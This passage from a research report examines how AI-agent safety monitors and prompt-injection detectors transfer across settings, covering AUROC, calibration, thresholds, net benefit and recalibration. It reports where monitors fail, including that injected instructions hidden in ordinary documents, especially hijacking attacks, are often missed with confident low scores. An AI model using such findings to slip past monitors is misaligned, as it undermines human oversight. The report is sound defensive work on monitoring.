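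If a monitor gives ordinary traces a 1% risk and attacked traces a 60% risk, and both figures are correct everywhere, its AUROC is 0.91 when 10% of traces are attacked and 0.61 when 90% are. The monitor is perfectly calibrated in both settings, but it ranks traces much worse in the second because most of the pairs AUROC compares there are two attacked traces with the same score. Calibration is guaranteed to carry over to a new setting only if the monitor is calibrated for every kind of case in the original setting and the new setting contains no other kinds.

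Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 heart disease models. As the theory predicts, the change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The data also included no measure of calibration, so half of the theory went untested. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that many diagnostic models include causes of disease, such as age, as well as signs of it.

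Like a diagnostic model, a monitor that reads a finished trace judges something that has already happened. But the causal direction is usually that of a prognostic model, because labellers derive the unsafe label from what the agent did. If they apply the same rules everywhere and the trace contains all the evidence they need, a calibrated monitor should stay calibrated when the mix of traces changes, but its AUROC should change. The large difference between the AUROCs of Sinha's probe against resisted attacks and against attack-free cases is consistent with the prediction about AUROC, although that probe forecast an action rather than judging a finished one.

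In synthetic collections such as ATBench, the pipeline chooses each label before it writes the trace, rather than labeling an existing trace. Changing only the share of unsafe traces from this pipeline would leave a monitor's AUROC unchanged but worsen its calibration. That experiment would not show that AUROC is stable on live traces, where the kinds of safe work also change.

When a monitor predicts an action before it happens, the outcome also depends on which agent is running. On the same 240 combinations of task, planted goal and attack template, Qwen obeyed 141 times (59%) and OLMo 100 times (42%). A monitor that read only the text before the action and was calibrated for Qwen would overestimate the danger from OLMo. Van Amsterdam's guarantees do not cover this situation, because the setting changes the outcome directly and not just the mix of cases. Different labelling rules cause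 a similar problem for monitors that read finished traces.

The simple probe's score in Sinha's pooled result is a relative distance, not a calibrated probability, so the result can't test whether calibration holds when the agent stays the same. A fair test would calibrate a monitor on one set of real traces and apply it to another set from the same agent, with a different mix of work and the same labelling rules. Under the theory, the monitor should stay calibrated, even if its AUROC changes. If neither calibration nor AUROC changes, van Amsterdam would take that as a sign that the two sets were too similar to test transfer.

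## What happens to thresholds and probabilities in a new setting

A monitor can keep the same AUROC in a new setting and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks unsafe cases above safe ones, while the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common unsafe cases are (the base rate) and where the threshold falls among the new scores.

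### Precision and F1 at different base rates

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions and flags 1% of safe ones. On 100,000 actions, half of them unsafe, it raises 45,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so its precision is 98.9%. If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe, it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe actions and raises 999 false alarms. Its precision falls to 8.3%, although its error rates and AUROC are unchanged.

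With a base rate of π, the general formula is

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

A quicker, equivalent method is to multiply the odds that a case is unsafe before the flag by recall divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio is 90 here, so a flag changes odds of 1:999 to 90:999.

F1 also falls as the base rate falls, because it depends on precision. The last two columns are for a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe cases and flags 10% of safe ones.

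| Base rate | Precision, 1% of safe cases flagged | Precision, 10% flagged | F1, 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 82.6% | 32.1% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Published precision figures often come from test data in which attacks or failures are common, as at the top of this table. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their own company's detector of malicious prompts on 16 public datasets and reported a precision of 99.6%. Their figures imply that about 73% of the 12,111 samples were attacks. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same recall (95.4%) and false-positive rate (1.0%) would give a precision of about 9%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detecting failed agent runs, but notes that 144 of the 165 runs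 had failed. If 5% of runs failed, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 20% to 43%.

The formula predicts precision well when the error rates stay the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector with an average precision of 95.5% on two pools of data in which most or all cases were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% of cases were positive, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%.

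An agent monitor's error rates often change in a new setting, because its false-positive rate depends on which safe cases it is given. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that the mix of safe cases affected precision as much as the base rate did. One detector in that study had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every correct one if 2% of runs were attacked, and about 250 if 0.1% were.

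AUROC measures ranking correctly at any base rate. Some researchers conclude from such results that it is misleading when unsafe cases are rare, but Van Calster and colleagues reject this in their guidance on performance measures, and they seem to be right. A buyer still needs to know more than how well a monitor ranks.

A company can raise precision by reducing false alarms or by checking fewer, riskier actions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that at a base rate of 0.1%, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are probably more common. Because the true base rate is rarely known, it suggests reporting precision for a range of plausible rates.

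### How far a threshold carries over

Developers often choose a threshold by limiting false alarms. They score a set of safe cases and place the threshold so that only the top 1% reach it. Safe cases in a new setting may score higher or lower, so the false alarm rate there may not be 1%.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested whether thresholds hold in a new setting, using a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. The researchers set thresholds that flagged none of the 192 safe replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. When they changed the request templates and the format of the source material, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 safe replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). Chance is unlikely to explain the increase because, if the replies were independent, a true false-positive rate above 1.6% would produce no flags in 192 replies less than one time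 in 20. The strict threshold also reduced the number of Luna replies correctly flagged from 11 of 19 to 1.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors of planted instructions on the outputs of agents' tools, using the detectors' default threshold of 0.5. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" a score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Testing it only on web pages would not have revealed these higher false alarm rates.

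The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was fairly stable between the two agent benchmarks. Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of detectors, was 0.67, so about five pairs in six were in the same order on both. The ranking is useful for ruling out detectors that flag too much, but the rates themselves changed. Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46%, and Prompt Guard 1's fell from 32% to 5%. The ranking by detection rate was less stable, with a τ of only 0.28 when Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on each benchmark.

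False alarms also add up over a task, because one task produces several tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of outputs in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 69% of tasks. Even a monitor that flags only 1% of safe steps would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step runs, if its false alarms were independent.

Goehausen and Sousa propose a direct measure of how well a threshold transfers. For each dataset, they find the threshold that gives 1% false positives on that dataset alone, subtract the threshold shared by all the datasets, and take the standard deviation of the differences. A small value means one threshold suits every dataset. On BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, for example, their detector's F1 was 80.2% at the shared threshold and 91.9% at one chosen for BIPIA. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the same 125 samples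 to choose that threshold and to score the detector.

They also split the combined data into five random parts and picked a threshold for each. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which they describe as tight clustering. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, so the choice of threshold hardly affected F1 on the combined data. But each part contained data from the same 16 datasets, so this stability is weak evidence about how a threshold would perform on a new dataset.

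### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studies what happens when a company chooses a threshold once and never changes it. It covers three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in a dataset of direct attacks, then tested the detectors at those thresholds on five test sets, including the original dataset.

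Two of the other sets hide an instruction at the end of an email or table. In one, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the other, which Biswas calls hijacking, it changes the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in code or another language. Another set contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The last contains only harmless prompts with words common in attacks. Biswas also tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. Each cell shows the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless texts flagged.

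| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks (original) | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% | 31% / 1% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% | 8% / 9% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% | 47% / 0.1% |
| Hijacking in documents | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% | 81% / 0.1% |
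| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% | – / 3% |

The three detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, and their false-positive rates ranged from 1% to 46%. The new sets were not always harder than the original dataset, where all three detectors missed more than half of the attacks. The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which Biswas thinks are close to what their developers built them to catch.

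Changing the harmless texts used to set the threshold greatly changed the share of attacks missed. Biswas set the larger Prompt-Guard-2's threshold on each of four sources, targeting 1% false positives, and tested it on the same 60 scam and misinformation attacks. It missed 22% with the threshold from the original dataset, 68% with the one from harmless documents, 85% with the one from the jailbreak set's harmless prompts, and 100% with the one from the trigger-word prompts.

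A bad threshold is easier to fix than poor ranking. On hijacking, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Resetting its threshold to flag 1% of harmless documents would reduce false alarms but raise its miss rate from 69% to 99%. One reason is that ordinary text around an attack lowers this detector's score. Harmlessly worded instructions scored 0.52 on average alone and 0.07 inside a document.

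The Qwen judge missed 81% of hijacking attacks even though its AUROC was 0.91. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so its threshold was too high for documents and a lower one would catch more attacks. Resetting the threshold may not fully fix the problem, although Biswas describes it as purely one of calibration. Biswas doesn't report how many attacks the judge would catch with a threshold reset on documents, and an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't guarantee a high catch rate at a 1% false positive rate.

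Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas gave the hidden instructions to two small Qwen models and found that about two in five succeeded. The detectors missed between 53% and 98% of the successful attacks, depending on the detector and the target model. The detectors were about as likely to miss an attack that worked as one that failed.

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, using the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks, which Biswas calls severity. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. This is partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold. The larger Prompt-Guard-2's threshold was 0.004, for example, so its severity could not be below 0.996. But the missed attacks' average scores were about 0.001 to 0.007, which is 2 to 30 times lower than the thresholds. Sending uncertain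 cases to a person would therefore not have caught most of these attacks, because their scores were too low to count as uncertain.

### What each calibration measure misses

A company that wants to set a threshold at a chosen level of risk needs scores that are accurate probabilities. Models that rank cases equally well can differ greatly in how accurate their probabilities are. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of 10-year heart disease risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. On 2 million patients, they ranked cases about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, because NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

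As the brain haemorrhage study showed, calibration can vary more between places than ranking does. Van Calster and colleagues, in their paper on why no model is ever simply validated, cite a model of death in hospital from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients. The prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for its AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, so a new hospital could see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

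Three measures of calibration are common, and each can look good when the probabilities are wrong.

**Calibration-in-the-large** compares the average predicted risk with the share of cases that are unsafe. The usual measure is the calibration intercept that de Winkel and colleagues reported, which is the α in

log-odds of being unsafe = α + log-odds of the score

For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, α was 0.81 instead of the ideal zero. If that error were the same at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an actual risk of about 20%. Errors that cancel out do not show up in α. If a monitor scores half its traces 0.1 and half 0.5, and 30% of each half are unsafe, the average score is correct, but the first half's scores are too low and the second half's are too high.

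**The calibration slope** measures whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines it as the β in

log-odds of being unsafe = α + β × log-odds of the score

The ideal calibration slope, β, is 1. If β is 0.5 and the intercept, α, is zero, a score of 0.9 means a risk of 75% and a score of 0.1 means a risk of 25%, so the scores are too extreme. The slope doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 even though its probabilities were too low overall. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, found that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

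**Expected calibration error** averages the gap between predicted and actual risk over groups of cases with similar scores, much as in the UniGuard results. For *N* cases in groups of size *n*,

error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average score − share unsafe|

Expected calibration error has no sign, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. It also depends on how the analyst groups the scores, and a large group of easy cases can outweigh a small group with large errors.

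Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the intercept and slope alongside a plot of predicted against actual risk, with confidence intervals, and ideally for important subgroups. The plot can show inaccuracies in parts of the curve that remain even when the intercept and slope are ideal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention a suggested minimum for such a plot of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample would need about 200,000 labelled actions to contain 200 unsafe ones.

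### Why a low calibration error can hide missed attacks

Suppose that *m* of *N* actions are unsafe, and that a monitor gives every action a score of at most ε, a number close to zero. It misses every unsafe action at any threshold above ε. Its expected calibration error is still small:

1. A group's contribution to the error is the absolute difference between the sum of its scores and its number of unsafe actions, divided by *N*.
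2. That difference can't exceed the sum of the errors on individual actions. Each safe action contributes at most ε/*N*, and each unsafe one at most 1/*N*.
3. The total error is therefore at most ε + *m*/*N*.

With 100 unsafe actions in 100,000 and ε = 0.01, the calibration error is at most 0.011, even though the monitor catches none of the unsafe actions at a threshold of 0.5. Adding safe actions makes *m*/*N* smaller. Biswas proves a version of this result for any group of *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* actions. The group adds at most *m*/*N* to the error, while the severity of the attacks stays at 1 − ε or more.

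In the clearest example from *Confidently Wrong*, which used documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 on all 838 documents and 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone. The attacks were 7.2% of the documents, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065, so they can account for nearly all of the overall error. If only one document in 1,000 were an attack, the same error on attacks would add less than 0.001 to the overall error.

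However, a calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone does not by itself show poor calibration, because this error is simply 1 minus the attacks' average score. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor can have a high one. If a monitor gives 100 actions a risk of 10% and ten of them turn out to be unsafe, its probabilities are exactly right, but its error on the unsafe ones is 0.9. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 also caught 47 of the 60 attacks, because the threshold was so low. Biswas's claim that the overall measure approved this detector where it was most dangerous is too strong, because the detector missed a larger share of hijacking attacks (69%), and its overall error there was 0.159.

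A low calibration error on mostly safe data is not evidence that a monitor catches attacks. Goehausen and Sousa reported a calibration error of 0.008, which is more reassuring than the same figure would be on live traffic, because most of their samples were attacks and many confident misses would have raised it. UniGuard's error of 8 points also came from test collections in which unsafe cases were common.

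### Net benefit

No calibration measure can determine whether catching more attacks is worth the extra false alarms. Medical researchers use net benefit for this, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. It weighs errors according to the threshold, just as ADNEX's 10% threshold implies that one needed operation is worth up to nine unnecessary ones. For a threshold probability *t*,

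net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case, so a value of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cancers in every 100 patients with no false alarms.

For monitors, it is easier to set *t* by first deciding how many false alarms a catch is worth. If a catch is worth 50 false alarms, then *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/50 and *t* is about 2%. The table applies this to two invented monitors that check 100,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe. The last two rows give net benefit multiplied by 100,000.

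| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions caught | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 | 99,900 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41.2% | 0.1% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| Net benefit if a catch is worth 50 false alarms | 70 | 68 | −1,898 |
| Net benefit if a catch is worth 20 false alarms | 40 | 65 | −4,895 |

Monitor A catches 20 more unsafe actions than monitor B but raises 900 more false alarms, so the two are equally good if a catch is worth 45 false alarms. A is slightly better if a catch is worth 50, and B is clearly better if it is worth 20. B has the higher F1 score however harmful a missed attack would be. A company that checks bank transfers might reasonably choose A, and one that checks calendar edits might choose B.

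The choice also depends on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were unsafe and both monitors kept their error rates, A would catch 200 more unsafe actions than B and raise about 890 more false alarms. A would be better if catching one unsafe action mattered more than avoiding about 4.5 false alarms.

A monitor's net benefit should always be compared with that of using no monitor. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a monitor with a negative net benefit does more harm than good. In medicine, the usual alternative may be to treat everybody. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery on every patient. The gain was small even though ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, partly because nearly half of the patients had cancer.

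The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but the thousandth is probably worse than the first because people start to ignore alarms. Goehausen and Sousa chose their 1% limit on false positives for this reason. The formula also gives every catch the same value, so a company whose agent both makes payments and edits calendars should calculate net benefit separately for each task.

Poor calibration can also reduce net benefit without affecting AUROC. A company that decides catching one unsafe action is worth 50 false alarms should flag actions with a risk of at least 2%. A threshold of 0.02 does that only if a score of 0.02 means a 2% risk in that company's setting.

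## Recalibrating a monitor with local data

If a monitor ranks traces well but gives the wrong probabilities, a company can often correct the probabilities without retraining the monitor. The company labels some of its own traces, compares the labels with the monitor's scores and fits a small correction. Medical researchers call this recalibration. It is one of several ways to update a model, and they need very different amounts of local data.

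### From a small correction to a new model

The basic correction uses two numbers, the calibration intercept *a* and the calibration slope *b*:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, nothing changes. Changing *a* alone multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor.

| Update | What changes | For a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Use the scores as they are |
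| Intercept | *a* | Raise or lower every score |
| Intercept and slope | *a* and *b* | Also make scores more or less extreme |
| Re-estimation | The weight of every predictor | Retrain a probe, or fine-tune the monitor on local traces |
| Rebuilding | The predictors too | Add new inputs, such as the agent's reasoning |

The PAGE score is a medical model that needed only a new intercept. It estimates the chance that a hospital will admit a child who comes to its emergency department. Rowland, Cotterill and colleagues (2020), in *Observational cohort study with internal and external validation of a predictive tool*, developed it at one English hospital, where 32% of visits led to admission. They then tested it at two other sites, where the rates were 6% and 8%.

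At site 2, the AUROC was 0.763, slightly below the original 0.779, and the calibration slope was 0.986, close to the ideal of 1. But the model predicted 2.7 times as many admissions as there were. The calibration intercept was −1.219, so subtracting 1.219 from every child's log-odds corrects the predictions. For example, a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, which the correction lowers to −2.07, a risk of about 11%, and a predicted risk of 60% becomes 31%.

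Rowland and colleagues chose not to make this correction because the original hospital was the most typical of British emergency departments in size and number of visits. This reason is weak, because the national admission rate is 13.8%. The original hospital also sent children with minor injuries to a separate service, which made its admission rate look higher. Rowland and colleagues recommend that each hospital choose its own cut-off. This works for a yes-or-no decision, but anyone at site 2 who read the score as a probability would still greatly overestimate the risk.

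### Choosing how much to change

Debray and colleagues advise researchers to measure how well the original model performs on local data before they change anything. Deciding how much to change is harder. Re-estimating every weight always fits the local sample best, but in a small sample much of the improvement is noise. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) propose a series of tests that allows a larger change only when the data clearly support it.

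1. Choose a significance level, usually 5%.
2. Test whether the fully re-estimated model fits the local data significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, keep the original.
3. Test whether it fits significantly better than the original with a new intercept. If it doesn't, change only the intercept.
4. Test whether it fits significantly better than the original with a new intercept and slope. If it doesn't, change those two. Otherwise, use the re-estimated model.

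Each comparison is a likelihood-ratio test, which asks whether the better fit is more than the extra parameters would produce by chance.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is slow-growing enough to be harmless. Doctors had developed the model with clinic patients, 20% of whom had such a cancer. The share was 49% among 278 men whose cancer was found by screening. The re-estimated model fitted far better than the original (a test statistic of 326, with 8 extra parameters), but not significantly better than the original with a new intercept (7.3, with 7 extra parameters, *p* = 0.40). The procedure therefore changed only the intercept, adding 2.58 to every man's log-odds, which raised a predicted 20% to 77%. Full re-estimation would have produced predictions that were too extreme for new patients, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.86,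 or 0.76 with only the first 100 men.

With enough data, the procedure can select re-estimation. It did so with data from 822 patients for a model predicting death after head injury, though the AUROC rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. In most smaller samples of the same patients, it kept the original model or changed the intercept and slope. In simulations where the original model was correct, it recommended an unnecessary update 5% to 8% of the time.

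The procedure also suits a company that plans to review its monitor regularly. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that the procedure led to fewer updates than recalibrating or refitting on a fixed schedule. A company that sees only a monitor's scores can't re-estimate the monitor's weights, but it can run a shorter version of the procedure in which the two-number correction is the largest change. It would test that correction against the original scores, then against a new intercept alone.

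### Correcting for a different base rate

A company with no labelled traces can calculate an intercept instead of fitting one, if it knows roughly how common unsafe traces are. Suppose a monitor learned its probabilities on a collection that was half unsafe, so a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one trace in 1,000 is unsafe at the company, the starting odds are 1:999 instead of 1:1. The same score then means odds of 9:999, or a risk of about 0.9%. In general,

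new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

In the recalibration equation, this sets *b* to 1 and *a* to the natural logarithm of 1/999, or −6.9.

The formula assumes that safe cases look the same in both settings, as do unsafe cases, and that only their proportions differ. The medical examples can test this assumption because the researchers also measured the intercept each model needed. The third column below is calculated from their patient counts and would match the fourth if the assumption held.

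| Model and new setting | Base rate, old to new | Intercept from the formula | Intercept needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's hospital admission, site 2 | 32% to 6% | −1.98 | −1.22 |
| Child's hospital admission, site 3 | 32% to 8% | −1.74 | −1.06 |
| Harmless prostate cancer, screening | 20% to 49% | +1.37 | +2.58 |
| Death after head injury, hospital survey | 23% to 34% | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| Serious infection in feverish children, same hospital later | 13% to 11% | −0.16 | −0.18 |

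The formula was accurate only when the hospital stayed the same. The head injury predictions needed no correction, because the patients in the survey had worse symptoms and the model had already predicted higher risks for them. For the PAGE score, the formula would have changed a predicted 30% to about 6% at site 2, but the correct figure was 11%. The children there were less ill, and the model's predictions already reflected some of that difference.

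The assumption is likely to fail more badly for a monitor trained on a collection like ATBench, whose safe traces are all attacks that the agent resisted. Suppose the monitor gives scores around 0.90 to 45% of unsafe traces and 5% of safe ones in the collection, but to only 0.5% of safe traces in the office. An office trace with such a score then has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, not the 0.9% estimated under the assumption. If the office's unfamiliar tools instead made routine work look suspicious, the true risk would be below 0.9%.

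The company also needs the base rate itself. It can estimate one from the share of traces that the monitor flags, if it knows the monitor's error rates:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this method on AI judges that choose the better of two answers. They varied the split in the labelled data while keeping the test data about evenly split. The method's estimates were off by less than 0.7 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to the judge's scores was off by about 14 points when the labelled data was split 30/70 or 70/30.

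This method is much less reliable when unsafe cases are rare. If a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one trace in 1,000 is unsafe, it flags 1.09% of traces and the formula gives the correct estimate of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate is 1.2% in the company's setting but the formula still uses 1%, the estimate more than triples to 0.32%. If it is 0.8%, the estimate is negative.

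Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting from unlabelled local data alone, unless it makes assumptions about how labels relate to the data. For example, a quarter of the traces with a certain score might be unsafe in one office and three quarters in another, even though the unlabelled traces look identical. A method that uses only those traces must give both offices the same probability, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

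### What recalibration cannot fix

Recalibration can't improve a poor AUROC, because the two-number correction keeps the traces in the same order whenever *b* is positive. If a monitor ranks traces no better than chance, ideal recalibration gives every trace the same score, the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated but can't separate unsafe traces from safe ones.

*RAGScope* (2026) describes a case in which only retraining could help. The system estimates whether an AI model's answer is supported by the documents it was given. When the researchers mixed data from all sources and split them at random, its AUROC was 0.879. When they held out one source, its AUROC on that source was 0.218, far worse than guessing. They then refitted the system's weights on labels from each source. With 25 labels per source, the average AUROC was 0.639, about the same as a simple score that needed no training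 (0.644). It reached 0.665 with 50 labels and 0.685 with 200. These modest results support the researchers' advice to use the simple score until local labels are available.

Recalibration also can't add detail to coarse scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026) reports that general-purpose models, asked to score without training for the task, returned only a handful of distinct values. A company can work out the right probability for each value, but it can't separate traces that share a value. If 3% of safe traces get the highest value, no threshold can catch any unsafe traces while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%.

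### Temperature scaling and local labels

Machine learning researchers often use temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a number *T*. A *T* above 1 moves the scores towards 0.5, which helps if a monitor is overconfident. In the recalibration equation, *b* is 1/*T* and *a* is fixed at zero. Platt scaling fits both *a* and *b*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case without the shift *a*.

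Temperature scaling can't correct for a large change in base rate because it rescales the log-odds without shifting them. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.55 if *T* is 10 and approaches 0.5 as *T* increases, but it never falls below that, however rare unsafe traces are. For the same reason, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out, temperature scaling changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. It would also have been the wrong correction for the PAGE score, which had a nearly ideal slope and a badly wrong intercept.

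A correction that works where researchers fitted it can fail in a new setting. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of *NEXUS*, a safety system for tool-using agents, from 0.085 to 0.013. But *NEXUS* (2026) measured this on 128 synthetic cases from the same source as the training data. Pham and colleagues found that every public guardrail they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format.

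Afrin and Shihab compared corrections fitted elsewhere with corrections fitted locally, using 13 AI models that judged whether answers were right on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarising and writing code. Platt scaling fitted on one kind of task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. This supports using local labels, but the two methods also differ in flexibility, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the labels. The test sets were also small, with 24 answers per task.

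They also tested whether a company could use a change in accuracy between tasks as a warning that an old correction had stopped working. The correlation was only 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Accuracy can drop by the same amount on two new tasks even though the old correction is exactly right for one and badly wrong for the other.

*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish text, provides evidence closer to monitoring. On text from an unfamiliar source, its F1, averaged over categories of harm, was 0.178 with the standard threshold and only 0.218 after Platt scaling fitted on the original data. For a later version, the developers fitted temperatures and thresholds for each category on 172 texts from the new source, and F1 on the other 348 was 0.699. This is evidence for local recalibration because the temperatures were fitted to the new source, although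 the developers describe it as evidence that temperature scaling transfers.

### What the labels cost

At a base rate of one in 1,000, a company would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen traces to find 100 unsafe ones. The number of unsafe traces it needs depends on what it wants to estimate, and the intercept requires the fewest. When unsafe cases are rare, the intercept's standard error is at least 1 divided by the square root of the number of unsafe cases. This gives the following best-case figures.

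| Unsafe traces labelled | 95% interval for the intercept | Odds could be wrong by a factor of | Random traces to label at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 0.62 | 1.9 | 10,000 |
| 25 | ± 0.39 | 1.5 | 25,000 |
| 100 | ± 0.20 | 1.2 | 100,000 |
| 250 | ± 0.12 | 1.1 | 250,000 |

The PAGE result at site 2 is close to this best case. With 600 admissions, the formula gives an interval of ± 0.08, and Rowland and colleagues reported ± 0.09. Even 25 unsafe traces would therefore help a company a lot if its scores are wrong by a factor of 100.

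Estimating the slope or drawing a full calibration curve takes more data. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulation more reliable than such rules. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 tests of a COVID-19 model whose predictions were exactly right. Each test had only 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and chance alone made many of the calibration curves look wrong. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives formulas for the AUROC, slope and intercept. To use simulation, a company would draw scores from its own traffic, generate labels from assumed probabilities and increase the sample until the intervals were narrow enough.

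A cheaper approach is to label more of the traces with high scores and weight the results. If the company labels one in 50 of some group of traces, each labelled trace counts 50 times when it calculates an average. Landesberg and Narayan give a version that also uses the scores of unlabelled traces. It takes the average calibrated score over all the traces, then adds a correction from the labelled ones:

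share unsafe = average score + (1/*N*) × Σ (label − score) / (chance of being labelled)

Here *N* is the number of traces, labelled or not, and a label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 traces are unsafe, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 999 safe ones. The company labels all 1,089 flagged traces and a random 2,000 of the other 98,911. With these 3,089 labels, it finds 90 unsafe traces and learns the exact precision of the flags, but it learns little about recall because the random sample will probably contain none of the ten missed traces. If the sample contains none, there could be as many as 148 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. If it contains one, that trace represents about 49 unflagged traces, and the estimated recall is 65%, although the true figure is 90%.

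The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave many missed attacks scores far below the threshold, so a company can't rely on labelling more traces just below the threshold to find the attacks its monitor misses.

Sampling by score doesn't bias *a* and *b* if the straight-line equation is correct, because it doesn't change the share of traces that are unsafe at each score. Adding known incidents to the sample changes that share and so causes bias. If a company includes every unsafe trace it knows about but only 1% of safe ones, the odds that a trace is unsafe will be 100 times too high in its sample, and it must subtract 4.6 from the fitted intercept. Vergouwe and colleagues assume a random sample of the local population, so a company that runs their procedure on a folder of past incidents should allow for how it chose them.

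### Checking whether an old calibration still holds

Because labelling is expensive, a company will want to reuse a correction when it changes the agent's model or instructions. To test whether the correction still works, Landesberg and Narayan propose labelling a small sample from the new version, subtracting each calibrated score from its label, and checking whether the average difference, called the mean residual, is zero. If it isn't, the old correction gives the wrong average.

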